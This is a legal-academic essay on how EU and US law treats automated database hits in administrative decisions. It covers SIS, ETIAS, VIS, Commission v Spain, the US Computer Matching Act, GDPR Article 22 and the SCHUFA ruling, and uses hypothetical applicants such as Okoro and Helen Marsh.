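Part of the problem is that courts generally review legal acts, which change a person's rights or duties, but not factual conduct, which changes only something in the physical world. Refusing Okoro's permit is a legal act, but moving his file to another cabinet is factual conduct, so he can't ask a court to annul the move.

A database search falls between the two. It appears factual, since a computer compares records and displays the result without changing Okoro's rights. But if the officer will almost certainly refuse once she sees a hit, the hit largely determines the outcome.

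EU law already gives data processing some legal significance. Demková notes that people whose data an authority processes have rights under the GDPR, which they can enforce before supervisory authorities and courts. Okoro, for example, can demand the correction of his alert. But these rights cover only the data, not its influence on a later decision. The prevailing European view is that only the final decision has legal effects for the person. This view leaves out what Demková, borrowing a phrase from the legal scholars Türk and Xanthoulis, calls the "primary indirect legal effects" of the processing on the decision that follows.

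Recognising those effects could change Okoro's case. A Portuguese court that treats the hit as a background fact need only ask whether an alert existed. One did, so the refusal looks lawful. If the court accepted that the processing had legal effects of its own, it would also have to ask whether the alert should still have existed. Okoro might be able to challenge the processing before anyone refused him a permit. The Austrian authority might also be held responsible for the lost permit as well as the outdated entry.

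The traditional rule makes people wait for a final decision, which spares the courts disputes about preparatory steps that never hurt anybody. Authorities searched SIS 6.9 billion times in 2021, a figure that Ferfecký takes from the book, and the great majority of those searches presumably found nothing. Waiting also does the individual little harm, provided that the court reviewing the final decision can examine the steps that led to it. The case for recognition is therefore strongest where the court cannot do so, for instance because the mistake happened in another country.

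Other lawyers would bring the hit under the GDPR's restriction by reading the word "decision" more widely. Davis and Schwemer, in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that it should include recommendations that lead to a particular outcome for an individual, so that the restriction would cover more semi-automated decisions. The Court of Justice has since taken a step in that direction for credit scores, when it asked in SCHUFA whether the score plays a "determining role". Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, expects that test to be harder to apply elsewhere, because the evidence in SCHUFA that the bank had no real discretion was unusually clear.

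### The thesis and the book

In the article, the doctrine mainly concerns what happens to the official, while the later work considers the person affected by the decision. Demková's thesis, *Effective Review in the Age of Information* (2021), uses SIS as a case study to examine how far supervisory authorities can protect people against decisions based on shared data. She finds that enforcement after the event is fundamentally weakened when the conduct behind a decision extends beyond an authority's national jurisdiction. Protection increasingly depends on earlier safeguards, such as a judge's authorisation or regular monitoring of the systems. She does not think these are enough on their own, and calls stronger review after the event the "absolute priority".

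Demková's book *Automated Decision-Making and Effective Remedies* (2023) focuses on the division of labour between states. As Ferfecký summarises it, one state enters the data, and another decides from them and answers for the decision, though it cannot reliably control whether the data are correct. The EU mainly keeps the system running. This is a firmer basis for the doctrine than the claim about output obsession, because even a sceptical officer in Lisbon with time to check could not find out from her own files that a Viennese court had annulled the ban.

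The book's chapter *Exercising effective review* (2023) also proposes the duty of care as the key criterion for courts, because the duty concerns information and a court can apply it more or less strictly depending on the context. The publisher's description calls the overall approach "deep procedural review". In Okoro's case, the court would ask what the Portuguese authority did to make sure that the alert was still valid, rather than decide for itself whether he deserved a permit. It could expect more of the authority where more was at stake. Such a standard may not be enforceable, however. A later chapter, *Effective remedies in the age of automation* (2023), names the limited and ambiguous powers of courts and other supervisory bodies as a critical reason why people remain vulnerable.

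### Can anyone measure decisional value?

To say that a hit "settles" a decision is to make a claim about cause and effect, and Demková supports it mostly with reasons why it should be true. One way to make the claim testable is to ask how often the decision would have been different if the output had been different:

decisional value = cases in which changing the output would change the decision ÷ all cases

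This is a proposed reading, not Demková's own definition, but it makes the doctrine testable. If officers given the same file with and without a hit nearly always reached the same decision, the hit would at most be assisting them.

The override rate is the share of outputs that officials depart from, and a low rate does not necessarily mean high decisional value. Suppose officers refuse every applicant who has a hit, so the override rate is zero. If all those applicants also earned too little to qualify, the officers would have refused them anyway, and the decisional value of the hit would also be zero. Agency records show what officers did after a hit but not what they would have done without one, so experiments, or comparisons of similar cases before and after an agency adopts a system, are better suited to measuring decisional value.

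A high decisional value is not always a bad sign either. Imagine two permit offices, each with 100 hits. In both, 80 hits are correct and call for refusal, 20 are false, and every applicant would have received a permit without the hit. The first office refuses all 80 applicants with correct hits and 10 of the 20 with false hits. The second refuses 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20. Each office refuses 90 people, so the overall decisional value is 0.9 in both. But false hits led to refusal 50% of the time in the first office and 90% of the time in the second, so the first is plainly better even though the overall values are the same.

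The useful version of the doctrine therefore predicts that officials will let false hits settle decisions nearly as often as correct ones. Testing this requires knowing what share of hits are false and what share of those officials catch. On the first, Ferfecký credits the book with valuable material on errors in SIS but complains that it leaves unclear whether they are isolated failures, as one would expect with so much data, or a systemic problem. Even a clear answer would not show what share of false hits officials catch.

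### Is a database hit opaque?

The officer in Lisbon could explain a match on a passport number to Okoro in one sentence. Demková herself says that automation is a spectrum, and that European information systems so far mostly use "medium-level" automation, with rules that people programmed in advance. Algorithmic opacity usually means that even specialists can't say how a system arrived at its output. This is a problem for some biometric searches and for machine learning, but not much of one for Okoro.

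The officer cannot see where the alert came from or whether the reasons for it still hold. This is also opacity, but of the source rather than the calculation. It can be worse in a system that draws on more databases. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe how EU migration systems bring together many authorities and large amounts of data from different places, often leading to decisions that nobody can trace and that officials justify poorly. They also treat data matching separately from profiling, because a person needs different reasons to contest each. Someone misidentified by a match needs to know which record the system linked to him, while someone flagged by a profile needs to know which characteristics counted against him.

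The distinction affects which remedy would work. Access to the Austrian file would quickly solve Okoro's problem, but publishing the program's code would not help him. Galetta and Hofmann draw a similar lesson from France, where a 2016 legal code gives people a right to information about the algorithms behind administrative decisions. They find the early experience unpromising, since knowing how a system works in general may not help a person understand the decision in her own case.

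### What automation adds to a paper file

Border guards had lists of unwanted foreigners long before SIS, and a police record or a doctor's certificate could settle a case as firmly as an SIS hit. Demková concedes that information was always fundamental to decisions, but she claims that technology has magnified its capacity and significance. That sounds more like a difference of degree than the change in the nature of decision-making that she also asserts.

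Some of the differences are still large. A clerk who fetched a paper file had to judge whether it concerned the person at the counter, whereas SIS makes the match before the officer sees anything. A paper list reached a limited number of border posts, while an outdated alert about Okoro can appear at any office with a terminal. Galetta and Hofmann add that an officer who distrusted one folder could look in the others, but an officer whose information comes from several linked databases cannot realistically repeat the search herself.

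If a paper record that nobody could check settled a decision, the person concerned would need the same protection as Okoro. The historical objection is therefore a good argument against making automation the trigger for special rules, but a weak one against the protection itself. A court that applied the duty of care to all unverifiable information would cover both the brown folder and the hit.

### When the information is reliable

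Officers may be right to give a hit strong weight, because second-guessing reliable information without learning anything new will often make decisions worse. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 hits on entry bans are correct and call for refusal. Officers who follow every hit make ten mistakes, all of them wrong refusals. If they instead rely on their impression of the file, and this leads them to discard half of the false hits but also 2% of the correct ones, they wrongly refuse five people and wrongly admit about 20. Total mistakes rise from ten to 25, which is an improvement only if a wrong refusal does at least four times as much harm as a wrong admission.

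Galetta and Hofmann think that good administration might sometimes require automated systems, which can consult more information than a person could and apply the same criteria to every claimant. They would rather ask how much a system improves an authority's performance than try to define an area of discretion where authorities may not use automation. They think it is nearly impossible to say where discretion begins, because most legal rules need some interpretation and programmers have to build some interpretation into the software.

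Demková replies that people must be able to verify reliability. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction* (2023), holds that automation must aim to improve both the quality of decisions and "the practical means for verifying that quality". Authorities can be badly mistaken about how good their information is. Palmiotto recalls that the UK Home Office accused tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test based on automated voice recognition. It cancelled visas, and some students were detained and deported. Audits and experts later found that the system was full of errors, and a tribunal concluded that its results deserved no weight.

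Even with a proven accuracy of 99%, ten people in the example are wrongly refused, and they need a way to show that their hits are false. If the law lets the officer consider circumstances such as a sick child in Lisbon, the officer must still assess the individual case even when the alert is perfectly accurate.

### Triage, suspicion and evidence

Palmiotto adopts Demková's term but objects that semi-automated decisions are too varied for a single category. Assigning an application to a caseworker differs from flagging the applicant as a security threat. She proposes classifying outputs by what officials use them for.

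Automated triage sorts cases inside the authority. After Brexit, the UK received more than seven million applications to its settlement scheme for European residents, and software helped assign them to caseworkers with suitable skills. Automated suspicion prompts further investigation. A Home Office tool for detecting sham marriages could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to 70 days before the wedding. Automated evidence helps prove a fact. In Canada, a refugee tribunal revoked the status of two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after concluding that they were Kenyan, not Somali. The main evidence was a photo comparison by facial recognition software. A court later found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

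This scheme is attractive because the law already has rules for suspicion and evidence. Suspicion must be reasonable and concern the individual. Palmiotto observes that the Court of Justice has applied this requirement to the screening of air passengers without first deciding whether the screening counted as an automated decision. Authorities must follow the rules on collecting evidence, and the person must be able to see the evidence and respond. In these terms, HMRC treated travel data as evidence when it suspended Child Benefit payments, although the Home Office had supplied the data only as grounds for suspicion.

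Triage can affect the result of a case even if no officer cites it as a reason, so it can carry more risk than the European Commission has argued. The Commission's reasoning was that an official who receives the wrong kind of case will pass it on. The Home Office likewise said that its visa streaming tool, which it withdrew in 2020, served only to allocate applications. But the tool sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and those levels determined how closely officers looked. Applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were refused more often. The counterfactual measure would detect such an effect because it compares outcomes.

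Okoro's hit only partly fits the scheme. It is evidence that an alert exists, so the right to see and answer evidence would let him show the officer the Vienna judgment annulling the ban. That right would help him much less if no court had annulled the ban and he wanted to argue in Lisbon that Austria should never have imposed it. An officer may weigh evidence and reject it, but the ban is another state's decision, and how far she may depart from it depends on the legislation behind the alert.

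## How much weight legislation gives a match

How far the Lisbon officer may depart from Austria's ban depends on what Okoro has applied for. He has applied for a residence permit, and if Portugal is considering granting it, the EU's 2018 regulation on the use of SIS for border checks requires Portugal to consult Austria first. Austria would have ten days to reply, and Portugal would have to take Austria's reasons into account, but Portugal would make the final decision. If Okoro had instead applied for a visa for a two-week holiday, the same alert would have required the consulate to refuse him, unless his case was exceptional, because the EU's Visa Code makes an entry ban a compulsory ground for refusal.

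The alert is identical in both cases, so neither the software nor the officer's trust in it can explain the difference. Legislation determines how much weight a hit carries. Some hits bind the official, while others require the official to assess the individual case, with no prescribed outcome. The weakest are only leads, which the official must verify independently before doing anything that harms the person.

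A rule that leaves the result open can still favour refusal. Portugal has to consult Austria only if it is considering granting the permit, so an officer who sees the alert can refuse without consulting Austria.

### How ETIAS will process an application

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visa-exempt visitors to most of Europe, such as Americans, Britons and Canadians, before they travel. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the procedure, which treats some matches as binding and others as open.

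The system is not yet in operation, so there is no evidence yet of how officials will use their powers under the regulation. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) reported on 12 August 2026 that the EU had postponed it again without a new date. Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* reports that the Commission's president told member states in October to expect a launch in 2027, but the Commission has not fixed the day. The system was still not running on 23 November, according to El Cronista's *España pedirá el permiso ETIAS a viajeros de 59 países y territorios* (2026).

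Suppose that Helen Marsh, an invented Canadian architect, wants to spend a week in Madrid. She fills in an online form with her passport details, address, education and occupation, and answers questions about criminal convictions, travel to war zones and past orders to leave a country. The ETIAS Central System then makes three kinds of comparison:

- It looks for her and her passport in European, Europol and Interpol databases. It checks, for instance, whether anyone has reported the passport stolen, whether a state has banned her from entry, and whether she has ever overstayed.
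- It compares her details with a watchlist of people whom Europol or a member state suspects of terrorism or serious crime, or thinks likely to commit it.
- It applies screening rules, which combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.

As Karaiskou and Vavoula explain, the Commission specifies the risks that the screening rules should address, using statistics such as abnormal rates of overstaying, and the ETIAS Central Unit then writes the rules. If border guards have often turned away travellers of a certain age, sex and nationality, a rule may flag applicants who fit that description.

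If nothing matches and Marsh has answered no to the background questions, the system issues the authorisation without an official seeing her form. The system can't refuse an application on its own.

If there is a hit, the Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, has 12 hours to verify it. Its staff check whether the application data match the data behind the hit. If they do not, and there is no other hit, the unit deletes the false hit and the system issues the authorisation. If they do match, or if doubts remain about the applicant's identity, the file goes to a National Unit in one of the member states.

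This verification should work well for database matches. If the Helen Marsh in an alert was born in another year, someone comparing the two records can see it. But almost every hit from a screening rule will pass verification, however poor the rule is at picking out dangerous people. Such a hit means only that Marsh fits a description, and she does fit it unless the software has misread her form. The National Unit will therefore have to do all the real checking of these hits.

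The National Unit normally belongs to the state that supplied the data behind the hit. If no state supplied data, as when a screening rule produced the hit, it belongs to the country where the applicant plans to stay first. The authorities must decide within 96 hours of the application. The Central Unit may use 12 of those hours, and any other state whose data also produced a hit has 60 hours to give its opinion. This could leave the National Unit with 24 hours. The deadline is extended only if the National Unit asks the applicant for more information.

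### Hits that oblige the official to refuse

Under Article 26(3)(a), the National Unit must refuse an applicant if SIS lists their passport as lost, stolen, misappropriated or invalidated, or if SIS holds an entry ban against them. The official can still point out that the alert concerns someone else. Once the match is confirmed, refusal is mandatory, although the official's name goes on the file.

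*Jog vs. technológia* (Csatlós 2024), a Hungarian study of ETIAS, describes these as refusals in which the law excludes discretion. Csatlós considers the grounds indisputable in substance because they rest on earlier findings by a court or authority about the person's own conduct. This overstates the databases' reliability. Even when an alert indisputably exists, a court may have annulled the ban behind it, as in Okoro's case, or the owner of a passport reported missing may have found it and forgotten to tell the police.

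Csatlós makes a better point about who decides. The file goes to the state that entered the alert, so that state's officials can usually find out why the alert exists. An Austrian unit could discover the Viennese judgment and have the alert deleted. However, Article 26 requires the unit to refuse without requiring it to look for the reason behind the alert.

The best argument for making hits binding is that an authority already exercised discretion when it imposed the ban. The Schengen states have no routine checks at their internal borders, so a person admitted by one lenient state can travel on to the state that banned her. If every National Unit could reconsider every ban, a banned traveller would need to find only one sympathetic official. The argument's weakness is that the authority based the ban on the facts at the time, and nobody has to check whether they have changed.

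The weight of a hit also doesn't follow the seriousness of what the person did. An official must refuse someone whom a state banned for overstaying, but may authorise someone wanted under a European Arrest Warrant, because that hit only requires an assessment. The regulation provides for such authorisations to support the aims of SIS, presumably because the police can arrest a traveller only if she arrives. If SIS lists a passport as stolen, the official must refuse the application, but if only Interpol's database lists it, the official must assess the case.

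The weight of a match can also change over time. If a state enters a ban against Marsh after she has received her authorisation, the National Unit must revoke the authorisation. If SIS reports her passport stolen at that stage, the unit must process the file manually, although it would have had to refuse her if the same report had appeared before she was authorised.

The European Parliament and Council allow one exception to a binding hit. The state that the applicant wants to visit may choose to issue an authorisation valid only on its own territory, on humanitarian grounds, for reasons of national interest or because of international obligations. It is up to the applicant to contact the Central Unit and explain, so an official who refuses Marsh because of an entry ban doesn't have to find out whether she was travelling to her mother's funeral.

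A hit that leaves the result open can become binding when a second state is involved. Suppose France and Greece have both refused Marsh a visa, and France handles the file because its entry is more recent. The Central Unit notifies Greece, which must give a reasoned opinion. If that opinion is negative, France must refuse, even if its own official has concluded that she poses no risk. The official need not add reasons to the file. If Greece does not answer within 60 hours, its opinion is treated as favourable.

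Europol's opinion has less force. The National Unit may issue an authorisation against Europol's advice if it records why, much like an authority that departs from an expert's opinion. The official still has a real decision to make, but agreeing with Europol is easier.

### Hits that oblige the official to assess

All other ETIAS hits require the National Unit to assess the risk and then issue or refuse the travel authorisation. The requirements are strictest for hits against the screening rules. Under Article 26(6), the unit may "in no circumstances" decide automatically on the basis of such a hit, and must assess the risks individually in all cases. Reviewers of air passenger records work under a similar rule.

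Most of the hits in this second group are records about the individual, such as an earlier overstay or a refused visa. Csatlós describes the whole group as assumptions that come from profiling, which is true of the screening rules but not of these records. The official can assess a past overstay by asking how long ago it was and what caused it, but a screening hit contains no fact about Marsh's conduct to assess.

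The authorities must grant the authorisation unless there are "factual indications", or reasonable grounds based on them, that the applicant poses a risk. If a rule flags architects in their forties from Marsh's city, the official cannot refuse her for being one of them, since that would base the decision on the hit alone. The official therefore needs some further fact, such as a forged employment letter or a false answer on the form.

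The regulation gives the official means of finding such facts but mostly doesn't require the official to use them. The National Unit may ask for more information or documents from a predetermined list, and the applicant has ten days to answer. It must ask only if another state it is consulting wants it to. It may invite the applicant to an interview in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. An official can therefore refuse an applicant with no information from her except what she put on the form.

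Article 26 does not require the official to consider how well the screening rule has worked. If 980 of the last 1,000 people it flagged proved harmless, an official who knew this would see the next hit as weak grounds for suspicion. But the official can fulfil the duty of individual assessment without knowing it, because that duty concerns the applicant's case, and the Central Unit is responsible for evaluating the rules.

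Some provisions do make a real assessment more likely. A previous refusal produces a hit, but Article 37(4) forbids the unit from automatically refusing a new application because of it. If the official is unsure whether there are sufficient reasons to refuse, the unit can issue the authorisation with a flag that recommends a closer check at the border. The system logs which data the official consulted and when, and the official must record a justification whether the application is approved or refused. An auditor could use these logs to find files on which the official consulted only the hit.

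### The revised Visa Information System

People who need a visa will go through similar comparisons under new rules for the Visa Information System (VIS), the EU's database of visa applications. The main difference, according to Karaiskou and Vavoula, is that software will never issue a visa on its own. Every application will go to the national authorities, even if there is no hit.

A visa officer must decide more than the automated comparison covers. The consulate must also examine why the applicant is travelling and whether she can pay for the trip. If there is a hit, officials must verify it manually and take the result into account in the risk assessment that the Visa Code already requires. National authorities verify these hits, whereas in ETIAS a central EU unit does so. VIS will also compare fingerprints and other biometric data, which ETIAS does not collect.

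A hit can remain just as binding when human involvement is greater. A consular officer reads the whole visa file, but an entry-ban alert is still a compulsory ground for refusal, even if the officer is persuaded that the applicant is honest, has a job to return to and can pay for the trip. Consular officers do have a better chance than ETIAS officials of noticing that a screening rule keeps flagging people who resemble ordinary applicants, because they also see applications that the software has not flagged.

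### Commission v Spain

The binding effect of an entry ban has one long-established limit. *Commission v Spain* (C-503/03), which the Court of Justice decided in January 2006, concerned two Algerian men, Farid and Bouchair, whom Spain had turned away because Germany had entered alerts against them in SIS. Both were married to Spanish citizens. Farid lived with his family in Dublin and Bouchair with his wife in London. Border officers refused Farid entry at Barcelona airport in 1999, and Spanish consulates later refused both men visas. Spain argued that it had done what the Schengen rules required.

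The Court held that the refusals were unlawful because the conditions for entering an alert differed from those for excluding a member of an EU citizen's family. A state could enter an alert on somebody only because it had once deported them for breaking immigration rules. Under the law on free movement, a state could exclude an EU citizen's husband on public policy grounds only if he was dangerous enough. An alert could therefore be correct without showing that the husband was dangerous enough for Spain to exclude him.

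The Court accepted that an alert is evidence of a reason to refuse entry, but required the Spanish authorities to corroborate it. Before refusing entry, they had to establish that the man's presence was a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The alert did not contain the information they needed to decide this, but Germany could provide it. Each Schengen state has a SIRENE bureau that supplies the background to its alerts, and the Court noted that these bureaux were supposed to answer within 12 hours.

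This meant that a hit started an assessment instead of binding the authority, but only for a particular class of people. If Farid had been single, Spain could have refused him because of the same alert without asking Germany about it. Under the judgment, an alert cannot settle a question that the authority who entered it did not have to answer, but there is no general right to have a hit investigated.

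When SIS contains an entry ban against a non-EU relative of an EU citizen who has free movement rights, Article 24(5) of the ETIAS Regulation requires the National Unit to find out why the other state imposed it. If the reason was a risk of illegal immigration, the unit must disregard the ban. ETIAS also does not apply screening rules about illegal immigration to these relatives or check whether they have overstayed. For all other applicants, the official need not look into the reason for the ban.

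### Matches that are only leads

EU legislation sometimes treats a hit only as a reason to look further. ETIAS is to draw on ECRIS-TCN, an index that shows which member states hold criminal records on a foreigner. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, authorities should not take a hit by itself to mean that the person has a conviction in those states. They must confirm that separately.

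The United States made this approach a general rule for federal benefits in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act of 1974. Before an agency may suspend, end, reduce or finally deny a payment because of a match, it must verify the information independently, notify the person of its findings and of the opportunity to contest them, and wait until the time for a reply has run out. That time is 30 days unless the benefit programme has its own period.

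The statute also defines verification, which most matching laws leave vague. The agency must investigate and confirm the specific information it wants to use against the person. For money, this includes the amount, the period when the person had it, and whether she actually had access to it for her own use.

Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, generally allows a single person no more than $2,000 in savings. Suppose a match finds a $6,000 account in the name of a claimant, Rosa Diaz. The bank confirms the name, number and balance, but the money belongs to her mother, and Diaz is on the account only to pay her mother's bills. An official who stopped at the bank's confirmation would have verified the record without establishing whether the money was Diaz's.

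HMRC could not have run its 2025 Child Benefit checks under such a rule, because the checks reversed the order the American Act requires. Even the 2024 pilot would probably have failed. The Act requires evidence for the suspicion that a claimant was living abroad, and the absence of a British wage meant only that HMRC had not found evidence against it.

This protection can lose the government money, because an agency that has found a true overpayment must keep paying during the notice period and may never recover what it paid. Congress relaxed the rule in 1990. The agency's Data Integrity Board, an internal committee that oversees matching, can now waive independent verification if the information is limited to a person's identity and the amount that another federal programme pays her, and if the board has a high degree of confidence that it is accurate. This makes sense where one agency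 is only reporting what it pays someone each month. The agency must still give notice and wait, and may act sooner only if delay could threaten public health or safety.

Larger exceptions come from the definition of a matching programme. The Act covers comparisons that test eligibility for federal benefits or recover benefit debts, along with some matches of federal staff records. It leaves out most matches that an agency runs within its own databases, many that use tax data, and those that a law enforcement agency runs to gather evidence in an existing investigation of a named person. Since 2016 it has also left out matches by inspectors general (the federal government's internal watchdogs) and by agencies working with them on an audit or investigation. The agency may not cut off Diaz's payment on the basis of an outside match today, but the Act might not apply if an inspector general ran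 that match, even though the data and the risk of error would be the same. The agency would then have to give her only whatever hearing the benefit programme guarantees.

These limits became important in 2025. In March an executive order told federal agencies to share data more freely to find waste, fraud and abuse, as far as the law allowed. It did not repeal the duty to verify benefit matches, but some of the largest new matches had other purposes. That summer the immigration enforcement agency ICE sent the tax authority, the IRS, about 1.28 million names, and the IRS returned addresses for roughly 47,000 of them. A federal judge suspended this sharing in November, relying on the confidentiality of tax records. The matching act was of little use because the match was meant to find people to deport, not to check eligibility for a benefit.

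The Department of Homeland Security also expanded SAVE, a service that checks immigration status, so that states could check their voter rolls in bulk. The League of Women Voters and others sued under the Privacy Act and other laws, and in November 2025 a judge declined to halt the expansion while the case continued. SAVE began as a way to check applicants for benefits, and the 1988 procedure suits them well. A voter whom SAVE wrongly flags as a foreigner needs verification and notice as much as Diaz, but eligibility to vote is not a federal benefit either. She depends mainly on what election law and her state require before an official removes her from the roll.

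### What each design leaves to the official

The designs differ in what the official has to establish and in what remains open once that is done:

| Hit | What the official must establish | What the official may then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ban, ETIAS or short-stay visa | The alert concerns the applicant | Nothing, apart from an exceptional permission limited to certain states |
| Negative opinion from another state, ETIAS | The other state has given it | Nothing, with the same exception |
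| Entry ban, relative of an EU citizen | Why the other state imposed the ban, and whether the person is a threat | To admit if there is no sufficient threat |
| Entry ban, residence permit | The other state's reasons, if a permit is under consideration | To grant or refuse |
| Screening rule, ETIAS | The risk that this applicant poses | To grant or refuse |
| Benefit match under the US Act | The specific facts, from an independent source | Whatever the benefit rules leave open |

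Statistics on human review can mislead if they combine these categories. For example, a National Unit might receive 1,000 confirmed hits, 400 from entry bans and 600 from screening rules. If it refuses all 400 people with bans, as it must, and 150 of the others, its overall refusal rate is 55%. But its officials had a choice in only the 600 screening-rule cases, and they refused 25% of those. The 400 compulsory refusals cannot be used to measure automation bias, because even an official who distrusted the system would have had to refuse those applicants.

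ETIAS will make this separation difficult. The European Parliament and Council require the Central Unit to report each year how many authorisations the system issued automatically, how many applications the unit verified, how many each state processed manually, and the grounds for refusals. One could use these figures to estimate how many false hits verification removed. But the required statistics do not include how many people passed the National Unit's assessment after each type of hit, and one would need that number to tell whether officials treat a screening-rule hit as a suspicion to investigate or as sufficient reason to refuse.

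The American rule can also leave the official with nothing to decide after a thorough check of the facts. If the official confirms that the $6,000 is Diaz's own and that no exemption applies, she is over the limit and the official must stop the benefit, whatever her circumstances. With an ETIAS screening hit, by contrast, the official has almost nothing to verify but wide freedom to judge the person.

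## When a human's involvement counts in law

An official's freedom to judge the person helps her only if the official uses it, and some officials approve every hit they see. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an authority that has an official approve each hit can argue that a person decided and that Article 22 does not apply. Courts and regulators disagree about how much that person must have done.

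### What an authority gains from a human

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This expressly includes profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as health, reliability, location or movements. Stopping Ana Reis's housing benefit has legal effects for her, so the open question is whether the decision was solely automated.

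The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the credit-scoring case known as SCHUFA, that the provision is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. An authority can therefore breach it even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The first two exceptions rarely help a public authority. Reis has no contract with the benefit agency, and her consent would mean little if she would lose the benefit by refusing. The agency would therefore need legislation. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such legislation may allow.

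Even if legislation authorised its automated decisions, the agency would have to tell Reis that it uses automated decision-making and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. It could use sensitive data, such as health records, only in narrow circumstances. Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision only under the contract and consent exceptions. But the CJEU relied on recital 71 to require legislation that authorises automated decisions to provide the same safeguards.

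If an official's approval takes the decision outside Article 22, the agency avoids all of this. It doesn't need a statute that authorises automation, and Reis loses her specific right to learn how the matching works. The agency still needs accurate data and a lawful basis for using them, and ordinary administrative law still applies.

Two agencies might run the same matching programme. In the first, software stops payments under a statute, and any claimant who objects can speak to an official, who must reconsider her case. In the second, an official clicks "approve" on every match without contacting anybody. If the click counts as human involvement, the second agency has fewer duties under data protection law, although its claimants are worse off. The restriction on automated decisions is therefore of little use unless the law can disqualify human involvement that makes no difference.

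### The regulators' test of meaningful involvement

The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, explained what counts as human involvement in its 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making and profiling. Its successor, the EDPB, later endorsed the guidelines. Under them, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must review it and consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people, without any actual influence on the result, does not meet this standard.

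HMRC would not meet this test just by showing that staff suspended the Child Benefit payments manually. The staff may have had the authority to leave a payment running, but HMRC's own view that the payroll check was too complicated for them casts doubt on their competence. They also did not consult the relevant payroll data until after the suspension.

Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, but some have reasoned similarly. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed each case. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained the reviewers' qualifications. An authority that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove what its reviewers do.

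The test is harder to apply to a reviewer who has authority, training and a full file but still follows the output. Her review might pass because the guidelines refer to authority and competence, but their reference to "actual influence" suggests that it would fail. In SCHUFA, the court largely avoided this difficulty by looking for the decision at an earlier stage.

### What the Court decided in SCHUFA

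SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay their loans. It calculates a score by comparing a person with others who have similar characteristics, on the assumption that they will behave alike. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong.

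SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors behind the score or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

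The CJEU said yes, provided that three conditions are met:

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court considered this broad enough to cover the result of a calculation.
- **It rests solely on automated processing.** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and software produced the score.
- **It has legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

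The Court concluded that a score with "a determining role" in granting credit is itself a decision. It did not have to decide whether the bank employee's involvement was meaningful, because it applied the word "solely" to how the score was produced rather than to how the loan was decided. A conscientious employee at the bank would therefore have taken SCHUFA's scoring outside Article 22 only if the bank had departed from the scores more often.

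The Court's second argument was that treating only the bank as the decision-maker would have left a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ any information about the logic of her score, and the bank might have owed it to her but generally would not have had it. The scoring would also have escaped the requirements of legal authorisation and safeguards. The Court saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

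The ruling made credit scoring of this kind unlawful unless an exception applies, and left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German legislation provided one. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The factual basis of the judgment is thin. The CJEU took the statement about refusals "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court and did not examine how the lender had handled OQ's application. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, call the premise questionable because credit agencies' contracts typically bar lenders from basing a decision on the score alone. The objection is weak if lenders ignore that clause, just as an instruction in a manual to use judgement is weak evidence that officials do so. But Boardman and Lölfing are right that the holding is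 conditional. If lenders give substantial weight to other factors, producing the score is not a decision under Article 22.

### From credit scores to database hits

Public authorities often divide their work as SCHUFA and the banks did. Genicot expects the ruling to affect every situation in which one body, public or private, uses a score or profile that another produced. In HMRC's 2025 rollout, the Home Office supplied the matches and HMRC suspended payment in every case it opened, a stronger link than the "almost all" cases in SCHUFA. British courts do not have to follow CJEU judgments made after Brexit, but an EU agency that worked this way would struggle to distinguish its practice from the one in SCHUFA.

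Gugliotta and Elbi (2024), in *Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?*, apply the Court's case law to ETIAS and the revised Visa Information System. The legislators intended the automated processing in both systems to support officials. Gugliotta and Elbi argue that automation might still take over, because caseworkers may review and question its recommendations less over time. They want Article 22, and the parallel rule for the EU's own institutions, to cover decisions with meaningless human involvement as well as those with none.

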